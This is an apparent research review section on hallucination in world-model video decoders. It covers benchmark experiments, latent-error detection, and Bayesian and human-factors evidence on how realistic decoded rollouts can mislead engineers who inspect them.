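Hansen and Wang studied when such errors occur. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of simulated video covering 210 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten to test it on unfamiliar scenes. They trained its decoder on pixel error and LPIPS, so it is neither an adversarial nor a diffusion decoder.

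Hansen and Wang describe two kinds of failure in the predictor, in addition to perceptual hallucination, which arises in the encoder and decoder. In one, the model ignores the action, so a cup moves the same way whether the robot pushes left or right. They test for this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error rises by at least 10%. In the other, the scene diverges into something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. They count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than the last frame repeated throughout.

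Their reconstruction scores show how severe perceptual hallucination, such as the maze redrawn with familiar walls, can be. The encoder and decoder reproduced frames with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks but only 17.3 on ten unfamiliar ones, which corresponds to roughly 120 times the squared error. The model only had to encode and redraw each frame, without predicting anything. Decoders that are neither adversarial nor diffusion-based can also replace one maze with another.

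Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true future:

- The round-trip residual is how far a predicted latent moves in the re-encoding test.
- Flow instability measures how much the predictor's estimate keeps changing in the later steps of denoising.
- Inter-seed variance measures how much the predicted latents differ when the predictor starts from different noise.

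Busy scenes raise all three signals, so each signal is divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, measured relative to the error from repeating the last frame.

That correlation may overstate how well the signals detect invention. Hansen and Wang also tested whether the signals could identify the tasks in which rollouts diverged, using a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, probably because rollouts of scenes with little motion can't easily beat repeating the last frame and so easily count as divergent. The signals are divided by motion, which makes them larger in the same scenes. Hansen and Wang take the agreement between three signals as evidence that each is real,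 but some of that agreement could come from the shared division. The signals were better than motion at identifying ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

Like any re-encoding test, the round-trip residual can't detect errors in anything the encoder ignores. It would be close to zero if the encoder gave the unfamiliar maze the same latent as a familiar one. In practice the residual was somewhat useful as a warning. It averaged 3.9 on the unfamiliar tasks and 1.3 on the familiar ones, so many of the pictures did not re-encode to latents close to the ones they were decoded from. A low residual on a particular maze would still be poor evidence that the walls in the picture are right.

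### Too little data or too little information?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". On this view, models hallucinate in situations that are rare in their training data, and better data would prevent it. According to the theory in earlier sections, decoders also invent detail because the latent lacks the information.

Their strongest evidence comes from further training the encoder and decoder on recordings that included the unfamiliar tasks, which raised reconstruction quality from about 17 to 38 decibels. The latent still had 4,096 numbers per frame, so it had always been large enough. Wan 2.1's encoder and decoder, which also use 4,096 numbers per frame but had learned from far more data, reached 36.6 decibels without extra training. Training only the predictor on new recordings barely improved the rollouts, so the main obstacle was the encoder,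 the decoder or both.

Rebalancing the original data also helped, but much less. The 20 tasks with the most frames had 26% of the total, and the 20 with the fewest had 0.7%. Training on every task equally often reduced squared error in rollouts by about 18%.

The two explanations are compatible. Poor coverage of mazes in training can leave an encoder unable to record a new layout, so the decoder has to supply the walls from its prior. But the latent could also contain the walls in a form that the decoder has not learned to decode. Hansen and Wang trained the encoder and decoder together, so their results do not distinguish these cases. Training only a new decoder on the unfamiliar mazes, as Bordes and colleagues did for street masks, would distinguish them.

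More data cannot prevent every invented detail. In the experiment with the randomly rotating triangle, the training objective favored discarding the triangle's orientation, and more recordings of the same kind would not have changed that. No amount of data can let a model predict whether a passer-by is about to nudge the table. Hansen and Wang's claim is best supported for failures on unfamiliar scenes, in simulations where the model could have learned the relevant details.

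Their experiments also show that much more accurate pictures can come with worse control. Before any training on the unfamiliar tasks, planning with the rebalanced model scored 0.276 on average, compared with 0.118 for random actions. The table shows the results after further training on 50 recordings per task from different sources. The rollout column gives the advantage over repeating the last frame.

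| Recordings used for further training | Reconstruction | Rollout | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to maximise the round-trip residual | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

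The model learned what the new scenes look like from recordings in which the robot does nothing, but it didn't learn what actions do in those scenes. Its pictures improved enormously, but its planning score fell. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, and that policy may have learned from these recordings to do nothing, which could explain part of the drop. Each score is also based on only three attempts per task. Still, reconstruction quality would have been a poor way to predict which of these models could plan.

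### Errors that are already in the latent

"Hallucination" can also refer to errors unrelated to decoding. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as hallucinated if the real environment could not have reached it from the current state with the chosen action. It distinguishes states that no action could produce, such as an agent inside a wall, from states that only a different action could produce.

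One study examined DINO-WM, a frozen world model that divides each frame into 196 patches and predicts a latent for each. In a rollout of a simple maze, the imagined agent had drifted by step 17 to a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. The decoded picture looked normal and matched the model's prediction, but the prediction was wrong. A better decoder would only show the mistake more clearly.

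The errors were concentrated in a few patches. The 20% of patches that looked most suspicious held about a third of the error in a single prediction and over 80% deep into a rollout. This may help explain why realism scores miss such mistakes. If a small agent is in the wrong corridor, nearly all of the picture is still correct, and the wrong part looks like any other corridor with an agent in it.

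Alrasheed and colleagues trained a network on latents of real frames to find the errors. They added noise to the latent that followed a given state and trained the network to predict the direction back to the clean latent. Given a world model's predicted latent, the network estimates how far each patch would have to move to become a plausible successor to the state. A large total suggests a hallucination, the patches with the largest values show where it is, and moving the patches in the estimated direction partly corrects it.

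The network detected hallucinations moderately well. Given one prediction with above-median error and one with below-median error, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time in an environment called Wall and 69% of the time in the maze. A much simpler statistical model was correct 65% and 63% of the time, respectively. Predictions with above-median error counted as hallucinated, so half of all predictions fell into that category by construction. This cutoff is a practical but inexact substitute for the definition of hallucination, since a prediction can have above-median error and still be close to a reachable state.

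Correction helped almost every prediction, but only slightly. It reduced the error of a single prediction by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in the maze. When Alrasheed and colleagues applied it throughout a rollout in Wall, the reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

Larger gains are difficult because the network can pull an impossible state back towards the possible ones, but it cannot identify which possible state is the true one. If the predictor puts the cup at the edge of the table instead of the middle, both positions are plausible, so the network has no basis for correcting the error. A second network checked whether the prediction matched the action, but it did no better than chance. The errors that mislead viewers most, those that produce an ordinary scene with something in the wrong place, are therefore the hardest for this method to fix.

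### How far realism predicts accuracy

Realism and accuracy tend to improve together when a change gives the model better information about the scene. Recordings of human play improved the pictures, the rollouts and the planning in Hansen and Wang's experiments, and semantic latents improved both FVD and action recovery in most of Nilaksh and colleagues' comparisons. One can improve without the other when a change mainly affects appearance, as the colour correction in the driving study did, or makes latents easier to generate but loses detail about movement. Readers cannot tell from a realism score alone which kind of change produced it.

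None of these studies kept the predicted latents fixed and changed only the decoder, so they cannot show how much an adversarial or diffusion decoder reduces accuracy. Several of them cannot show whether the decoder caused any of the errors.

| Result | What changed or was compared | Where the difference or error could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Physics scores from Motamed and colleagues | Entire video generators | Any component |
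| Sharper streets from Sharifullin and colleagues | The predictor, with the same decoder | The predictor |
| Video quality from Nilaksh and colleagues | The latent, and with it the decoder | Any component |
| Action errors from Nilaksh and colleagues | The latent, with no decoder involved | The encoder or predictor |
| Redrawn scenes from Hansen and Wang | Real frames and their reconstructions | The encoder or decoder |
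| Latent errors from Alrasheed and colleagues | Predicted latents and latents of real frames | The predictor |

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could save the latents from one set of rollouts, decode them with a regression decoder, an adversarial decoder and a diffusion decoder, and measure the cup's position and colour in each set of pictures. Any consistent difference in accuracy would have to come from the decoders.

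## How a realistic rollout can mislead the person inspecting it

A person who watches a decoded rollout usually has no output from a second decoder to compare it with. Suppose an engineer checking a driving model sees a pedestrian step off the kerb in a rollout. The decoder may have added the pedestrian, but the engineer will naturally conclude that the model predicted one. That conclusion is only as reliable as the decoder's record of drawing pedestrians when the latent contains them and not otherwise.

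### What a pictured pedestrian is worth

Bayes' theorem turns that record into a probability. Let X be the claim that the latent encodes a pedestrian, and let S be the event that the picture shows one. Then

odds of X after seeing S = odds of X before × P(S | X) / P(S | not X)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the picture shouldn't change the engineer's mind at all.

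In a made-up example, 5% of latents encode a pedestrian. The decoder draws one for 95% of those latents and for 20% of the rest. Out of 10,000 latents, 500 encode a pedestrian, and the decoder draws one for 475 of them. It also draws one for 1,900 of the other 9,500. So only 20% of the 2,375 pictured pedestrians were in the latent. A pictured pedestrian is evidence that the latent encodes one, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, but it is still four times as likely to be the decoder's invention as the model's prediction.

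If the decoder drew every encoded pedestrian, the share of drawn pedestrians that are in the latent would rise only from 20% to 21%. If it invented pedestrians for 1% of the latents without one, rather than 20%, that share would rise to 83%. The engineer therefore most needs to know how often the decoder draws pedestrians that aren't in the latent, and can't tell this from how realistic the picture looks.

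### Why convincing pictures are weak evidence

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the same argument about generative AI in science. It compares how often a result looks convincing when the claim behind it is true with how often it looks convincing when the claim is false. Developers train generative models to produce plausible outputs, not directly to produce true ones, so the rate for false claims can rise until it almost equals the rate for true claims.

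The main example is the reconstruction of images from brain activity. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to identify the true image among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones pass 1% of the time, by chance, the ratio is 90. If a result initially has a 5% chance of being genuine, passing the realism test raises that chance to 5.3%, while passing the harder test raises it to 83%.

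As with pairwise identification, the harder test works only if the wrong candidates are hard to rule out. For a rollout, the wrong candidates could be recordings that begin in the same kitchen with the same cup.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also explain why people overrate convincing results. A viewer compares a detailed picture with everything that could have appeared, so a good match seems like a remarkable coincidence. But the generator can produce only a small part of that range, and most of what it produces is plausible. In their illustration, the viewer imagines N = 1,000,000 possibilities, while a convincing result actually appears once in k = 50 attempts when the claim is false. If true claims give convincing results 90% of the time, the viewer acts as if the likelihood ratio were 900,000, when it is 45. They call the gap *phantom evidence*:

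Δ = log(N / k)

Here N/k is 20,000. A higher resolution widens the gap because it increases the number of pictures the viewer can imagine but not the number the generator can produce.

Showing only the best result weakens the evidence further. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one convincing result if the claim is false rises from 2% to 33%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to about 3. With 35 attempts, that chance is above 50%.

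Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference, that the size of the gap depends on assumptions about what the viewer imagines, and that their main example comes from their own earlier research. The calculation in the pedestrian example needs no such assumptions, but someone still has to measure the decoder's two rates.

### When more samples help

The engineer could decode the same latent three times. Suppose that, for a given latent, only the decoder's noise determines whether it draws a pedestrian. All three pictures will then include one 86% of the time if the latent encodes a pedestrian, and 0.8% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a pedestrian in all three would raise the probability that the latent encodes one from 5% to 85%.

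Agreement between pictures decoded from the same latent is much weaker evidence if some latents lead the decoder to invent the same detail every time. Suppose that one in ten of the latents without a pedestrian represents a crossing outside a school. The decoder adds a pedestrian to these 95% of the time and to the rest about 12% of the time. The overall rate of invention is still 20%, so a single picture is as informative as before. But three pictures with a pedestrian now raise the probability that the latent contains one to only 34%, and no number of further pictures could raise it to 35%. With an adversarial decoder that takes no random input, repeated decoding would leave the probability at 20%, where the first picture put it.

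Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the value of correlated results. If every pair of n results has the same correlation ϱ, together they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ϱ)

independent results. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are worth about nine and 1,000 are worth about ten. The formula assumes normally distributed measurements, so it is only a rough guide for a yes-or-no detail such as a pedestrian.

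The engineer can look for details the decoder invents repeatedly by decoding latents from similar streets known to be empty. This is a *negative control*, a test in which the thing of interest is absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that a control has to go through the whole procedure. If the engineer normally picks the clearest of five pictures, they need to do the same for the control.

### Hazards that disappear

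A decoder can also leave out something that the latent contains, but this is a minor problem in the pedestrian example. The decoder draws an empty road for 25 latents with a pedestrian and 7,600 without one, so when the image shows an empty road, there is only a 0.3% chance that the latent contains a pedestrian.

Rare objects are more of a concern, because the decoder prior favours typical scenes. Suppose 1% of latents encode a ladder lying in the road. The decoder has learned from thousands of clear roads and hardly any ladders, so it draws the ladder only 30% of the time. It invents one for 0.1% of the other latents. If the picture includes a ladder, there is a 75% chance that the latent encodes one too. But a picture of a clear road lowers the chance that the latent encodes a ladder only from 1% to 0.7%, so it should barely reassure the engineer.

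Pathologists have approved pictures with this kind of omission. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, studied adversarially trained networks that turn microscope images of unstained tissue into pictures of how it would look chemically stained. The researchers stopped training some networks early to obtain faulty pictures. Three pathologists rated the pictures without seeing the chemically stained tissue. They reached a consensus on 127 kidney pictures, 61 from undertrained networks, and on 99 lung pictures, 40 from undertrained networks. They accepted some of the faulty pictures, including kidney pictures missing several nuclei present in the tissue.

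The experiment doesn't measure how often pathologists miss invented or omitted detail in normal use. Huang and colleagues asked about staining quality rather than faithfulness, and they classed pictures as faulty by which network made them, so some may have been accurate. But the missing nuclei show why an omission can be hard to notice, since plausible tissue can cover the place where a nucleus should be.

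The automatic checker AQuA rejected every picture from the undertrained networks in this comparison. It converts a picture back into an image of unstained tissue and stains it again, repeating the cycle several times so that errors build up, much like a repeated re-encoding test. But AQuA accepted a lung picture that the pathologists rejected. The picture consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in AQuA's training data.

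An object can also go missing before the decoder receives the latent. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports an example from Crafter, a survival game, in which a world model and the real game received the same actions. Lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the imagined one. The comparison doesn't show which component left the lava out, and the predictor had no information about lava that was still out of view. A separate score of how far to trust the rollout gave some warning, falling to 0.16 by the sixth step, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts that started in calm scenes.

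### How people judge realistic pictures

No known study tests how well people inspect decoded world-model rollouts. In *HaWMPO* (2026), people labelled 50 short clips from a robot world model and judged 18 to be hallucinated. The researchers used these labels as the correct answers when testing an automatic detector, so the experiment didn't measure how accurate the people were. Evidence about inspectors has to come from studies of other kinds of images.

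In *Naive Realism* (2005), Smallman and St. John reviewed their experiments on military displays for the US Navy. Users preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft and expected to perform better with them, but they were better at identifying abstract symbols, partly because many real aircraft look alike, whereas designers make symbols easy to tell apart. Realistic perspective views also led people to misjudge distances. Smallman and St. John call this misplaced faith in realistic displays *naive realism* and attribute it to a belief that seeing is easy, accurate and complete.

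Their work on noticing changes is the closest to watching a rollout. People monitoring a busy display sometimes detected changes at close to chance level, and they were overconfident in their ability to notice them. A table that automatically listed the changes improved response times by up to 80% and reduced misses to zero. An instant replay was less useful than no aid because participants missed new changes while watching old ones, although many had expected it to help. Similarly, a list of the cup's positions that a probe reads from a world model's latents might be more useful than watching the rollout again.

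These displays contained accurate information that people read badly, so the experiments don't test invented detail. The article also describes their designs only briefly. A later article with nearly the same title, *Naïve Realism* (2011), reports that many evaluations have also found that more realism often makes performance worse.

Face enhancement is closer to decoding, because the software has to add detail that a small image lacks. Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022), in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, reduced photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 by 20 or 32 by 32 pixels. They enlarged each one eightfold, once by plain interpolation, which leaves it blurred, and once with a neural network that sharpens it. They asked 135 volunteers to name the faces and kept the answers of 126. Each volunteer saw every celebrity once, 15 blurred and 15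 sharpened.

The sharpened faces looked much better than the blurred ones, but on average people recognised them no more often. The mean difference was just under one percentage point, in favour of the blurred faces. The effect varied widely between faces, with sharpening raising recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points and lowering recognition of Hillary Clinton by 25. Tommy Lee Jones's sharpened picture looked good, but recognition of him fell by 14 points, probably because the network had changed the shape of his eyes and mouth.

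One version of the survey had 96 usable responses and the other only 30, so the results for individual faces are less certain than the average. Three of the four researchers worked for a forensic software company. The researchers counted both wrong names and blanks as incorrect, so the results don't show whether sharpened faces led people to name the wrong person more often, which is the error that matters most when someone inspects a picture.

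People tend to find adversarially sharpened faces more realistic than smooth ones, even when the sharpened faces are less accurate. In a survey of 51 people for *Multiple Exemplars-based Hallucination for Face Super-resolution and Editing* (2020), about 60% judged the sharpened versions more realistic, although the smooth versions scored higher on similarity to the original photographs.

Better-looking medical scans don't always help with diagnosis. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, all three readers gave higher overall quality ratings to scans reconstructed by a neural network, but their detection of blood clots did not differ significantly. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a network improved image similarity from 0.68 to 0.78 when reconstructing scans from a quarter of the usual measurements,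 but diagnostic performance fell. This result is weaker evidence about human readers than the CT study because the researchers used cancer-detection software as a stand-in for diagnosis, with one radiologist checking 30 cases.

### Can people spot what a model has generated?

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites one large experiment in which people distinguished generated faces from real ones no better than chance, and training helped very little. In another experiment it cites, the people who made the most errors were also the most confident.

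A later experiment, *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, did not reproduce the chance-level result. Participants classified about 65% of both real and generated faces correctly, which the researchers suggest may be because the faces they used came from a different generator. Accuracy also depends on what the pictures show. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly identified 58% of generated images of everyday scenes but only 40% of those from a set of special scenarios. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large international study in which people often performed at or below chance, and another study in which they identified AI-generated artworks with moderate accuracy.

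Someone inspecting a rollout has a different task, because they already know that the decoder generated every frame and have to decide which details came from the latent. The face experiments suggest that they can't rely on noticing when something looks wrong, but the experiments didn't test engineers who knew the model well and had plenty of time.

### The case for realistic pictures

Realistic pictures can make information easier to read when the information is there. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours in two versions of the same scans, both reconstructed by neural networks. With the sharper version, their average detection score rose from 0.797 to 0.842, and their combined false alarms fell from 332 to 244. The share of tumours they found did not change significantly. *Low-contrast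 lesion detection in neck CT* tested readers on CT scans of artificial necks containing faint lesions. Their detection score was 0.724 with a neural-network reconstruction, compared with 0.696 and 0.671 with two older methods.

A sharper decoder could help an engineer in the same way if the latent contains a pedestrian that a regression decoder draws too faintly to notice. Suppose that a regression decoder draws a recognisable pedestrian for 60% of the latents that encode one and for 2% of those that don't, and that 5% of latents again encode a pedestrian. The regression decoder would be better for confirming that the model predicted a pedestrian, because when it draws one, the latent would encode one 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the sharp decoder. The sharp decoder would be better for ruling a pedestrian out, because when it draws an apparently empty road, the latent would still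 encode a pedestrian only 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the regression decoder.

Blur also hides errors. If a predictor places a cup two pixels too far to the left, a viewer may notice the mistake in a sharp picture but miss it when blur spreads the cup's edge over 13 pixels. But poor image quality also seems to make people more cautious. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people felt at least somewhat certain in 52% of their judgements of original images, but in only 23% after re-digitisation had degraded the images. Their accuracy fell too, so some of that caution was appropriate.

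An engineer who knows a decoder's error rates can avoid being misled. In the first pedestrian example, an engineer who knew the figures would treat each pictured pedestrian as a 20% possibility and investigate it. There is some evidence that people benefit from such figures. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who judged faces with help from an AI system did better when they were told how accurate it was than when they had to work this out themselves. But even when they knew that the system was right 90% of the time, they were right only 65% of the time, much less often than if they had always followed its advice.

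A decoder's error rates are probably harder to use, because they differ between objects and scenes. An average error rate of 20% is misleading for a scene outside a school if the decoder draws a pedestrian in such scenes 95% of the time.

### Which questions a decoded rollout can answer

The approximate position of a large object in a decoded image is usually reliable. A decoder that puts a cup in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong, so training strongly favors using any position information in the latent. The main exceptions are objects that were present in every training scene, like the grey boxes in LeWAM's decoded rollouts, because the decoder can draw them without that information. An inspector can rule out this possibility by moving the real object and checking that the decoded one follows.

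Comparisons between rollouts are also fairly safe if the decoder and its noise stay the same, as in V-JEPA 2's test with the gripper open and closed. A single comparison can still mislead when the decoder is close to a threshold. A slight change in predicted brightness might be enough to make it add a pedestrian, even though the latents differ only in brightness. If the same difference appears across many scenes and noise samples, a threshold effect is much less likely to be the cause.

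Small objects in a decoded image are unreliable because they contribute little to the pixel error, so the decoder can add or remove them without increasing that error much. Apparent contact is unreliable for a similar reason. If a frame 320 pixels wide covers 80 centimetres of table, a gripper that stops five millimetres short of a cup leaves a gap of only two pixels. A decoder trained on many images of grippers closing around cups may fill in that gap. RoboJEPA's planning results are therefore better evidence about contact than its decoded images.

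Text and numbers are risky because a generative decoder can make a guess legible. *Trustworthy SR* (Korkmaz, Cirakman and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for enlarging small images, where several digits or letters may fit the same blurred original. The method is to generate many versions with a diffusion model, have people select the most likely ones and average those. This might produce a better guess, but people also choose according to what they expect to see. Even if the people selecting agreed on a road sign's speed limit, that wouldn't show that the latent contained the number.

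The exact timing of events in a rollout is unreliable whenever the decoder fills in frames between latents. In GAIA-1, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.2 metres between one predicted frame and the next, and the decoder determines when within that gap the car starts to brake.
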